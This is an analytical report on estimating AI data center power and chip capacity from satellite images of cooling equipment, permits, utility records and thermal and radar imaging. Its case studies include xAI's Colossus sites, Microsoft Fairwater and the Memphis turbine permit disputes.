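Newer chips can make the difference far larger. Epoch AI assigns the same 79 MW of IT power to every building at Omaha, where Google uses several generations of its own TPU chips. The first building, which opened around April 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which probably opened in mid-2026, has an estimated 111,000. Epoch AI projects 401,000 for a fifth building, expected in July 2028. That projection depends on chips Google has yet to install, in a building it had not started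 as of May 2026, but even the completed buildings differ almost threefold.

Operators sometimes disclose which type of chip they use. When they don't, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. For a Microsoft data center that was operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s. For a Google data center that began operating in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations. This reasoning could be circular, because some of the ownership estimates are based on the same data centers. For example, Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips rely on its analysis of xAI's sites. Epoch AI says it infers chip types using only the independent parts of the ownership data.

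Data sheets can also mislead. Nvidia normally advertises performance "with sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the arithmetic, and the advertised figure is twice the one that applies to most uses. The name GB200 can also confuse, because it refers to a "superchip" that contains two B200 chips, so an NVL72 server has 36 superchips but 72 chips. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who speak of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. An analyst who misunderstood either term could be wrong by a factor of two even with a perfect estimate of IT power.

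When an operator has disclosed its chips, an analyst can work backwards from the number of chips to IT power. Epoch AI considers this method more trustworthy than the cooling model and uses it to check the cooling model where possible.

### How the cooling model has performed

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of the equipment at two sites, presumably including Omaha, and describes its estimates for them as near-perfect. For other sites, it compared its cooling model's results with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those values. The reference values were sometimes estimates themselves, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the cooling model was wrong.

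These comparisons are also a weaker test than they appear. Epoch AI says in a note that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. Tuning is a reasonable way to improve a model, but a tuned model usually fits the sites used to adjust it better than new ones. The range of 77% to 118% therefore mainly describes how well the model reproduces cases its developers had already seen. A stricter test would tune the model on some sites and compare its estimates with data from the others.

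Manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could be larger elsewhere. The same cooling unit can remove more heat when the outside air is colder or the liquid reaching it is hotter. Its actual capacity could therefore be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the conditions the operator has chosen to run it in. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice.

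For a new site, Epoch AI's overall margin is a better guide than the tuned comparisons. It puts 80% of IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 either way. If the hypothetical 100 MW site does use B200s, the 80% range is 34,000 to 67,000 chips, or 86,000 to 169,000 H100-equivalents. If the errors are symmetrical and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one estimate in 120 would be wrong by more than a factor of two. At the database's launch, Epoch AI wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". The margins are narrow enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, but often too wide to distinguish it from a 130 MW one.

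Colossus 2 provides a test outside Epoch AI's own validation. SemiAnalysis reported in *xAI's Colossus 2* that the site had 119 air-cooled chillers by 22 August 2025. It estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX later disclosed approximately 110,000 chips and 210 MW.

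The result is encouraging, but the estimate's accuracy depends on what SpaceX meant by "compute power". If Epoch AI is right that the term covers only the servers, the site's total IT power was 239 MW and the estimate of 200 MW was 16% too low. The gap would be larger if the 200 MW also included heat from lights and power supplies. The analysts may also have had some idea of what number to expect, because Elon Musk had posted about the Colossus sites several times. The nearly identical counts show that counting adds little error when the equipment is easy to recognize.

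Musk had said that Colossus 2 was running at 1 GW, and xAI advertised 550,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. At 2,093 watts each, those chips would need about 1.15 GW of IT power. In January 2026, Epoch AI used the same method and found only 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. It concluded that the site couldn't run that many chips at full power, even in winter. Even if the true capacity were twice that estimate, 700 MW would be far too little.

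The cooling count indicated how many chips xAI could run, not how many it had bought or installed. Forecasting also remained difficult. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site's facility power to pass 1 GW in February 2026, but in January it moved that date to May. Its later record lists 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in June, which suggests that facility power passed 1 GW between those two months.

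The June figure comes from SpaceX's filing. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, 10% less than that figure, and that the site's own power plants could supply about 900 MW. This agreement is weaker evidence than the count from August 2025, because the researchers already knew what SpaceX had disclosed. But the power plants are a useful second check, because a mistake about chillers would not affect an estimate based on turbines.

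### Misread and missing equipment

All of these estimates assume that the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW for a single building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts that building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter as much. An error this large would almost never happen if errors followed the bell curve above, so the factor of 1.4 is a poor guide to the risk of misidentification.

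The mistake is easy to make because the site's fans are slightly larger than those on Omaha's cooling towers. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* counts 172 of them, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across. But a cooling tower removes much of its heat by evaporating water, while more than 90% of the Fairwater facility relies on a closed loop of liquid, filled during construction and continuously recirculated, according to Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*. Because that liquid does not evaporate, each fan removes much less heat. If the 172 fans serve the whole 369 MW, each handles only a little over 2 MW, compared with 15 MW at Omaha.

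Epoch AI realized that something was wrong because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A fourfold underestimate might have been harder to notice, since a large building with modest cooling could be an ordinary data center. The cooling model is no longer listed as a basis for the Wisconsin estimate, which rests on satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and data about chips.

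That estimate is still open to dispute. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) puts the capacity of Microsoft's first facility there at 114 MW (72 MW in one hall and 42 MW in the other), less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. SynMax does not say what its megawatt figures cover, so the two organizations may be measuring different things. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of demand from Microsoft in the area in 2026, which fits Epoch AI's figure better. Epoch AI notes, however, that the grid operator's number doesn't fully agree with its estimates either.

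The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Their cooling system is hard to analyze from above, so Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence for them. This gap is serious because Amazon owns some of the largest AI sites, including the one in New Carlisle.

xAI's first Colossus site shows another difficulty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for it ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation describes as in line with the published expected capacity of 300 MW. So they were, but a range this wide would have fitted a site of 220 MW or 480 MW just as well. Epoch AI now gives a single figure of 340 MW of IT power. In May 2026, Anthropic, which has an agreement to use the entire site, announced that it would have more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips there.

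Anthropic's numbers make 340 MW plausible, but they are a weak test of the cooling model because Epoch AI's figure is based on the number of chips. The site's 200,000 H100s and H200s account for 278 MW, and its 30,000 B200s for 62 MW.

The cooling at Colossus was especially hard to interpret because xAI was replacing it. By September 2025, xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and was adding large cooling towers, and Epoch AI's figure for the site's IT power falls from 340 to 268 MW for the period. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers. This explains the unusual mixture of cooling towers and chillers in the October 2025 image that the Federation of American Scientists analyzed. An analyst who counted both systems might have treated the outgoing chillers as permanent, while one who counted only the towers could have missed chillers that were still running.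 The wide range may partly reflect this, though the Federation does not explain how the range arose.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because they show so little about chips and power consumption. They made this argument about a year before Epoch AI published its database.

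Heim and Pilz are right that cooling equipment doesn't reveal the type of chip. The cooling model gives the same IT power whether the chips are H100s or B200s, so Epoch AI identifies them from ownership data or company statements. At Google's Omaha site, for example, an analyst could estimate the power of each building perfectly and still be badly wrong about its computing capacity if they misidentified the chips.

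An image alone does not give the number of chips, but an image and a known chip type together can give a useful estimate, as they did at Colossus 2. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 110,000 chips closely matched SpaceX's later disclosure because the firm was right that xAI was installing GB200s. If it had assumed H100s, it would have estimated roughly 140,000 chips from the same 200 MW, with about half the total computing capacity.

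The objection is correct that analysts cannot tell from cooling equipment how much power a site is using, but it is too pessimistic about estimating how much the site could use. A chiller can look the same at a quarter of its load as at full load. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that analysts cannot determine how fast the fans are turning, and it treats the results as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use. Still, the evidence from Colossus 2 suggests that analysts can estimate a site's power capacity, often well enough to check an owner's claims. They also need that estimate to work out how many chips the site can run at once.

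In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to help decide which parts of the campus to include. According to its *Huawei Horinger*, the west and south zones have the cooling capacity typical of AI work, but the north zone does not. The site has an estimated 170 MW of IT power, 18% as much as Colossus 2, but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its computing capacity is low relative to its power partly because Huawei's Ascend chips perform less computation per watt. Epoch AI also assumes that only about 76% of the rack space is in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district.

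Colossus 2 would still have more computing capacity than Horinger even if the estimates contained fairly large errors. If Epoch AI had underestimated Horinger's power by a factor of 1.4 and overestimated that of Colossus 2 by the same factor, Horinger's capacity would rise from 7% to about 14% of Colossus 2's. If Horinger instead used B200s throughout, its 170 MW would supply about 205,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of Colossus 2's capacity. If both the power estimates and the assumed chip type were wrong in these ways, the figure would still be only about 36%.

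## Permits, utility records and company statements

Permits, utility records and company statements can give a building's planned capacity before there is anything to photograph, and some also name the owner or the chips. Analysts can estimate capacity from cooling equipment only once that equipment is in place. Companies and officials write these documents for their own purposes, such as controlling pollution or informing investors, which affect what the documents include and how far analysts can trust them.

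### What each document is for

Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators and any gas turbines, because both pollute the air. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. According to Epoch AI, applications often also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Many local governments post these files online, and Epoch AI's researchers sometimes use an address from one to locate a site they couldn't find in satellite images.

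Forty 3 MW generators can supply 120 MW. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole facility at its peak, which would imply a 120 MW site, but if the operator backs up only half its load, the site's peak is 240 MW. Epoch AI says that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. A site may also have backup other than generators. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the main emergency source is a bank of batteries and the second is gas turbines, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association.

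Building permits cover structures, while water permits cover construction runoff, wastewater and its reuse. Even a precise figure in a water permit can be easy to misread. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Public Hearing for SOP-24025* (2025) describes a plan to take up to 13.5 million gallons of treated wastewater a day for reuse next to Colossus. That volume is a maximum, and ProPublica reports that the recycled water will also go to a steel manufacturer and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company. An estimate that assumed Colossus evaporated all of it would imply roughly 1.4 GW of heat removal, about four times Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power.

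In a tax agreement, a local government gives up revenue in return for investment. Epoch AI used one to study the Goodnight data center, a project of the developer Crusoe. But no such agreement exists if the company doesn't ask for a tax break. ProPublica found that xAI had sought none in Memphis and that the building was already zoned for industry, so no elected body had to review the project.

Grid operators have to plan for new demand, and some publish the large loads they expect. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024, many of them data centers. A single figure may cover an area with several buildings, and it describes how much power customers expect to need.

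Companies also disclose information voluntarily. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of GPUs for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Elon Musk has posted several times about xAI's Colossus sites. Such statements can be the only public source on chips, but they can be premature, as Musk's claim of 1 GW at Colossus 2 was. Filings to investors are more trustworthy because a company can face legal penalties for misleading them.

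Most of these documents describe plans. Evidence of equipment in place comes from inspection reports, utilities' statements about the power they deliver, and explicit company statements about what is already running. The difference mattered in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI, now SpaceXAI, applied in 2026 for permits to build. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that state inspectors visited on 16 July and confirmed that construction had already affected about 30 acres. On one property, it seemed to have begun around the start of the year. An analyst who waited for the permit would have dated the work at least six months late. Thirty acres cover about 1,200 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so a satellite could have revealed the clearing much sooner.

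### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI has six sources on the power capacity of the Abilene site. These give a facility power of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Some sources report capacity directly, while estimates from the others depend on Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. The site's substations and gas turbines are also clues to its capacity.

Epoch AI chose the value it considered "most trustworthy and consistent" rather than the middle of the range, which is about 165 MW. This is reasonable when some sources are better than others, but it depends on judgment, and Epoch AI's account of its methods doesn't list the six values. A high figure isn't necessarily a mistake, because substations and power plants often have capacity in reserve, and an estimate based on them can exceed what the building will ever draw.

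Agreement between sources raises confidence to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each of six estimates has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the margin Epoch AI gives for its IT power figures. If their errors were independent, their average on a logarithmic scale would have an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.15. Averaging n estimates this way multiplies the error of a single estimate by √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink only to about 1.29. If five of the sources had copied the sixth, all six would agree, but ρ would be 1 and the margin would still be 1.4.

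At Abilene, the GPU count and the power capacity come from the same Crusoe report, so an estimate based on the GPU count would not be a fully independent check on the capacity. Comparing the two could reveal an inconsistency, but they might still agree if Crusoe had exaggerated both. The cooling equipment is a better check because Crusoe had to buy and install it. But engineers size chillers, substations and turbines for the same planned load, so agreement among them is evidence of the building's design, not of how much power it uses.

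Copied figures are harder to notice in databases. The Federation of American Scientists notes that public listings such as Data Center Map and Baxtel draw on permits, news articles and other open sources. If two listings give the same capacity for a site, both may have taken it from one press release. An analyst therefore has to trace each figure to its origin before counting it as independent evidence.

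### The turbines at Colossus

xAI's project in Memphis became public on 5 June 2024, and the company soon began installing gas turbines there. Residents noticed them and told the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group that later represented the project's opponents. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* recounts that on 1 August the group asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits for the site, and that the department had none. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) also cited the department as saying that the turbines had no air permit.

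xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, for 15 turbines. The Federation of American Scientists instead writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. This conflicts with the health department's own statements that summer, and the Federation may have confused temporary turbines with the permanent ones in the later application.

Aerial photographs then provided the first full count of turbines at the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* describes the photographs, which were taken with the help of the flying organization SouthWings and show 35 turbines. Their combined capacity was 422 MW, about the same as a nearby Tennessee Valley Authority gas plant. The law center sent its findings to the county on 9 April 2025.

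The photographs did not show how many turbines were running, and Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were. Later that month, the Southern Environmental Law Center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera and reported that more than 30 were operating. The programmer Simon Willison, citing the *Guardian*, gave the number as 33, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said that "nearly all" were hot. These three accounts describe the same thermal images, so they amount to one observation. It is still strong evidence against the mayor's claim, since a turbine that isn't running should soon cool down.

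There was a separate dispute over whether the turbines needed permits. Officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days without one, according to Fortune (2025). Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. The health department disagreed that the turbines were illegal, and the Memphis Flyer reports that it considered the temporary ones irrelevant to the application for 15 permanent ones. Under the county's view of the law, an application for 15 turbines was therefore consistent with having 35 on the site.

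In June 2025, the NAACP threatened to sue xAI. By then, satellite images showed that xAI had removed some smaller turbines but installed three larger ones. An image from 1 July still showed at least 24 turbines, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The next day, the county approved the permit for 15.

xAI's supporters stressed how clean the permanent turbines would be. The Greater Memphis Chamber said that their pollution controls would limit nitrogen oxides to 2 parts per million, 92% below the federal threshold. When the NAACP and its allies appealed against the permit two weeks later, xAI called the appeal "baseless" and politically driven. It told WREG, a Memphis television station, that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those covered by the permit. The image from 1 July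 doesn't contradict this, since xAI had two weeks to remove the rest, and a decommissioned turbine can remain on site.

The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in its satellite image from 19 October 2025 and concluded that xAI was keeping to its permit, which allowed 15. The count supports the claim that xAI had no more turbines than allowed, but it doesn't show whether xAI met the permit's other conditions, because an optical image cannot show how much nitrogen oxide a turbine emits or how many hours it runs. Even to check the number of turbines against the limit, the Federation needed both the image and the permit.

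### The rulings on temporary turbines

The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot in December 2025, so it did not decide whether the turbines at Colossus had needed permits. A month later, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its rules for new turbines. In a passage of the revision quoted by the NAACP, the agency said it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution, not as "nonroad engines", the category local leaders had relied on.

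By then, the same dispute had moved to Southaven, just across the state line from Colossus 2, where state regulators had exempted xAI's trailer-mounted turbines as mobile and temporary. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* dates its thermal footage of the running turbines to late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA's statement. The NAACP sued in April, and its complaint cited at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. That is about 18 MW per turbine, so an analyst who assumed the 12 MW average from Colossus in Memphis would have underestimated the Southaven plant's capacity by about a third.

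The number of turbines kept growing and reached 69 by October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The state had approved an air permit for 41 permanent turbines in March, but these were delayed, so it let xAI keep some of the temporary ones for another five months. An analyst with only the permit would have known about xAI's unfinished plant, but not about the 69 turbines already there.

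The US Justice Department asked Judge Debra Brown to dismiss the lawsuit, describing the data center as a matter of "paramount national security". She refused on 19 October. On 30 October, she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. xAI had argued that they were, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and that citizen lawsuits under the Clean Air Act were unconstitutional. The state regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the ruling did not bind it.

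The ruling supports the interpretation that xAI's opponents put forward in Memphis, but it concerns only the Southaven plant and doesn't end the case. The judge had yet to rule on the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines, and on 30 November Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the federal government was seeking permission to appeal. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the company had said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

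### The third substation

Utility records at Colossus were less disputed, and analysts can use them to check the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of roughly 150 MW for the third substation, which was based on its size. In May 2025, the utility said xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 142 MW coming through the new substation and 8 MW through an older one. The utility was building another substation to supply a further 150 MW that xAI had requested. The Federation's estimate was therefore about right, but it relied on a neighboring substation of known capacity, and substations of the same size can have different capacities if their voltages or layouts differ.

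Adding up a site's power sources can also overstate its demand. In the spring of 2025, the grid connection and the 35 turbines together could provide about 572 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power implies a facility power of about 476 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. The total supply was about 20% higher than that, perhaps because xAI kept some turbines in reserve.

### Missing names and missing records

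A search for a company's name can miss its permits. The Greater Memphis Chamber describes the Colossus Water Recycling Plant as an xAI investment, but the applicant in the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) is CTC Property LLC. The state's hearing notice lists the applicant as "CTC Properties LLC", so a search for either exact name could miss the other document. In Southaven, MZX Tech LLC, an xAI subsidiary, bought the site and obtained the permits.

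Neither name was a very good disguise. The water project had "Colossus" in its title, and the hearing notice placed it beside xAI. A shell company with a bland project name and a remote site would be much harder to connect to its owner. An analyst could still look for an address, executive or contractor shared across filings, but would first need a reason to examine that company.

Confidentiality agreements can also keep people who know about a project from discussing it. Colossus shows how few people may know about a project early on, even without evidence of a formal agreement. NPR (2024) found that the city councilwoman for the district learned of the project only when it became public, and that other council members heard the night before or the same day. The mayor, the chamber and representatives of the utilities already knew. Tenants can remain hidden longer, because an air permit identifies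 the owner or operator of the generators, which may not be the company renting the chips.

Epoch AI says that local governments in the United States differ in what they publish, and that regulations differ even more between countries. Without permits, it cannot predict a site's development as far ahead, especially before construction begins. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, cited no permits for the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates. Satellite images were enough to check what Khazna said it had already built, but the planned capacity of 100 MW came only from the company.

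## Thermal, radar and electrical signals: telling whether a site is running

A count of chillers or a permit can indicate how much power a data center could use, but a site with all its equipment in place may still be waiting for chips or a grid connection. Optical images seldom show whether a site is running. The Federation of American Scientists points out that construction alters large areas of land, while a finished data center changes very little on the outside.

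Heat is more direct evidence that a site is running, because the cooling equipment of a working AI hall must release it somewhere. But a thermal camera detects only a small part of that heat.

### How much heat a camera can record

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, each square meter emits εσT^4 watts, where T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. The emissivity ε is close to 1 for most roofing materials but much lower for bare metal.

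Suppose a data hall has a 5-hectare roof (50,000 square meters) at 300 K, or 27 °C, and its surroundings are 10 K cooler. With an emissivity of 1, the roof radiates this much more than the same area of the surroundings:

5.67 × 10^-8 × (300^4 − 290^4) × 50,000 ≈ 2.9 million watts

If the site draws 100 MW, these 3 MW are only about 3% of its heat. Wind carries off some too. The blogger Andy Masley says that outdoor surfaces in a light breeze lose, in total, at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree of extra warmth. At that rate, the roof would lose 5 to 7.5 MW in all.

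The other 90 MW or so leaves in moving air or evaporated water. Air would have to flow through the cooling equipment at about 10 metric tons a second to carry off 100 MW while warming by 10 K. A thermal camera on a satellite records almost none of this heat directly, because it works at wavelengths where air is nearly transparent. It can record the warmth of surfaces the air has passed over, such as coils and fan housings.

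Sunlight also heats the roof, delivering about 50 MW at noon in clear weather. If the roof absorbs 30% of that, it takes in 15 MW, five times the extra radiation in the example. According to Masley, building surfaces are 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day. A warm roof in the afternoon is therefore poor evidence that anything is running underneath it. Night images are better, especially those taken several hours after sunset.

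### Warm units and total load

Thermal images are more useful for comparing pieces of equipment. If half the chillers in a row are warm at night and the rest are as cold as the ground, the warm ones are probably running. They have all had the same weather, so the analyst doesn't need their exact temperatures.

Converting that pattern into megawatts is much harder. The heat a fan removes depends on how much the air warms and how much air flows through, and a thermal image gives at best a rough idea of the warming. If twice as much air flows through a chiller, it can remove twice as much heat with its exhaust at the same temperature.

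The number of warm units can still give an upper limit on the heat being removed. The chillers at xAI's Colossus 2 had an estimated capacity of about 1.7 MW each. If 36 of 60 such chillers at a site were warm, they could remove at most about 61 MW. But all 60 might be warm at a load of only 30 MW, because operators often save electricity by running many fans slowly instead of a few at full speed. Some cold units may also be spares, so they don't necessarily show that part of the site is idle.

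Heat from transformers is another possible clue. The heat from their windings rises with the square of the current, so at half load the windings produce a quarter as much as at full load. But a transformer's core also gives off heat whenever it is connected to a live supply, even if the building uses no power. A slightly warm transformer therefore shows that electricity has reached the site, but not that the chips are on.

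Even hot chillers don't prove that AI chips are working. Before a data center opens, engineers commonly test its power and cooling systems with large electric heaters called load banks. These can make an empty hall look busy for a few days. Cold equipment, such as SynMax found at Vineland, is stronger evidence that the chips are not working, provided that the hall has no other way to release heat.

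### What coarse thermal images show

Free thermal images are usually too coarse for comparing chillers. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating surface temperatures in cities, reports that the US government's Landsat program provides one thermal image every 16 days, at a resolution of 100 m and accurate to about 3 K.

The 5-hectare roof would cover about five Landsat pixels. If cooling equipment 10 K warmer than its surroundings filled a tenth of one pixel, it would raise that pixel's average temperature by about 1 K. An analyst might still notice this difference by comparing pixels within one image, since some errors affect all of them alike. The analyst could not tell which piece of equipment caused it.

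A dispute about even coarser data shows the danger of attributing warmth to computing. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) compared surface temperatures before and after data centers started operating. They used NASA satellite data from 2004 to 2024 on a 500 m grid and considered 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas. After removing seasonal effects, they found that the surface was on average about 2 °C warmer after a data center opened than in the preceding years. They attributed the difference to the data centers, assuming that these released enough heat to affect their surroundings.

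The buildings themselves are a better explanation. One pixel on this grid covers 25 hectares. Masley calculates that 2.5 hectares of new roofs and pavement, 20 °C hotter than the grass they replaced, would raise the pixel's average by 2 °C; an empty warehouse could have the same effect. Judge (2026), an analyst at the Uptime Institute, reaches a similar conclusion in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*. He adds that most of the sites were small, around 10 to 20 MW, and that their waste heat leaves in a plume instead of spreading evenly over the ground.

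Masley also tested the waste-heat explanation under a deliberately generous assumption, that all the heat from a 100 MW site goes into the ground within 1.6 km. That would supply about 12.5 watts per square meter, enough to warm the surface by roughly 1 °C. Marinoni and colleagues found about 1.5 °C of warming at that distance. Masley thinks 2 to 5% of the heat is more realistic, which would warm the surface by only a few hundredths of a degree.

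Masley's account doesn't explain why the average temperature jumps at about the time the data centers open, since their roofs and parking lots should have warmed the pixels earlier. He first suggested that builders add these surfaces at the very end, then withdrew the part about roofs after readers objected. The opening dates may be imprecise. A sudden jump doesn't fit waste heat well either, because operators usually add load gradually. Comparing the data centers with warehouses of similar size and age would be a better test, as would checking whether the warming increases with a site's power.

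### SatVu's images

SatVu's satellites take much finer thermal images, with a resolution of 3.5 m, so the example roof would cover about 4,100 pixels. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, compared its cameras with those of Landsat and Europe's Copernicus program: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." The article calls SatVu's cameras 30 times more powerful, which is close to the ratio of Landsat's pixel width to SatVu's.

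SatVu's best-known data center image shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. In a press release of 16 December 2025, SatVu said heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. It described this as "near-real-time activity", but the image was probably about two years old. HotSat-1 operated from June to December 2023 (ESA, *About HotSat-1*), before its camera failed (Payload, *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*).

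SatVu did not name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which consumes 700 MW. SatVu's release gives no estimate of the load and no operator's records to compare with the image. The claim that warm areas correspond to active equipment and cold areas to dormant equipment is physically reasonable, but the company has an interest in making it, and a single image cannot test it without such records. Like an AI data center, a bitcoin mine turns nearly all its electricity into heat, but its buildings and cooling systems may be different.

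SatVu's next satellite, HotSat-2, reached orbit on 30 March 2026. Its first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), were of a refinery in Cuba, another in India and a gas liquefaction plant in Australia. The images that The National's *Oil pipeline damage to be tracked by heat-sensing satellites* (2026) described in August showed Saudi refineries. None of these was an AI site. (The August article calls the satellite HotSat-3 and dates its launch to April, which conflicts with SatVu's own account of HotSat-2.)

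The Cuban image comes closest to an independent check. HotSat-2 photographed the refinery on 25 April, and two days later the government announced its first products from domestic crude. But SatVu did not publish the image until 7 May, so outsiders could not have used it to predict the announcement. The company also said the Australian plant was running at 50% of capacity, but did not explain how it derived that figure from the image. Refineries have furnaces and flares hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, so success there would not show that the camera can measure a chiller's load.

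Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, which limits its ability to measure absolute sea temperatures. But at 4.3 micrometers, a surface at 310 K emits about 43% more than one at 300 K, compared with only about 15% more at 11 micrometers, close to where Landsat measures. Warm equipment should therefore stand out in HotSat-2's images at night, but by day the camera also picks up reflected sunlight.

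Thermal cameras record the temperature of outside surfaces, and an analyst has to infer what is going on behind them. SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* explains that SatVu's camera cannot see through walls. Thomas Cobti, SatVu's vice president for business development, therefore overstated its abilities when he told Payload that thermal imagery lets customers see "what is happening underneath the structure". The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signs of heat from data centers to be visible at 3.5 m resolution, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from pictures of refineries. A convincing test would have analysts estimate the load at several AI sites from thermal images before seeing the meter readings.

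### Drones and repeated images

Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to help determine when data centers start operating and what cooling and power equipment they have. Its timeline for Colossus 2 is based partly on drone images. Images from a low-flying drone can show individual fans and the sides of a building. The thermal flight over xAI's turbines in Memphis had the same advantage.

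However, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that a state can keep drones and aircraft out of its airspace, while satellites need no cooperation from the country below. The best thermal evidence is therefore easiest to collect where residents and reporters can already get close.

Taking many images of the same equipment could also help analysts estimate load. *The Urban Observatory* (2019), which describes a camera system for studying cities, reports that infrared images of a skyline, taken over time, can show individual heating and cooling vents switching on and off. If a unit is always either off or at full power, the share of time it is on gives its average load, so a unit that is on for 60% of the night averages 60% of its full load. This method fails for variable-speed equipment, which is common in large data centers.

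*The Urban Observatory* suggests feeding such observations into energy models trained on consumption data. Training one for data centers would require operators to share meter readings from at least some sites. Satellites would also have to pass over frequently. SatVu says a future constellation could offer up to 20 passes a day, which would be enough to follow daily patterns but not a fan that cycles every few minutes.

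### What radar adds

Radar is most useful for monitoring construction at cloudy sites, because it can image the ground through cloud on every pass. ESA's Sentinel-1 satellites provide free radar images at a resolution of about 20 m, and commercial satellites can provide resolutions much finer than 1 m.

A radar image records the strength of the returning echo. Smooth pavement looks dark because it reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite, while metal frames and the corners between walls and ground look bright because they send much of it back. A building site should therefore brighten as its steel structure goes up. At Ajman, radar images from April and May 2025 might have narrowed down when Khazna's contractors erected the steel, although cranes, containers and reinforcing bars can also look bright.

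Analysts can also compare the echo's phase, its position within the wave cycle, between two passes along nearly the same orbit. If the ground hasn't changed, the phase difference is consistent across a small area, a property called coherence. Excavators and fresh concrete disrupt coherence, but so do rain and growing plants. A loss of coherence over bare ground can reveal earthworks too subtle to change the brightness of the image, but not what is being built.

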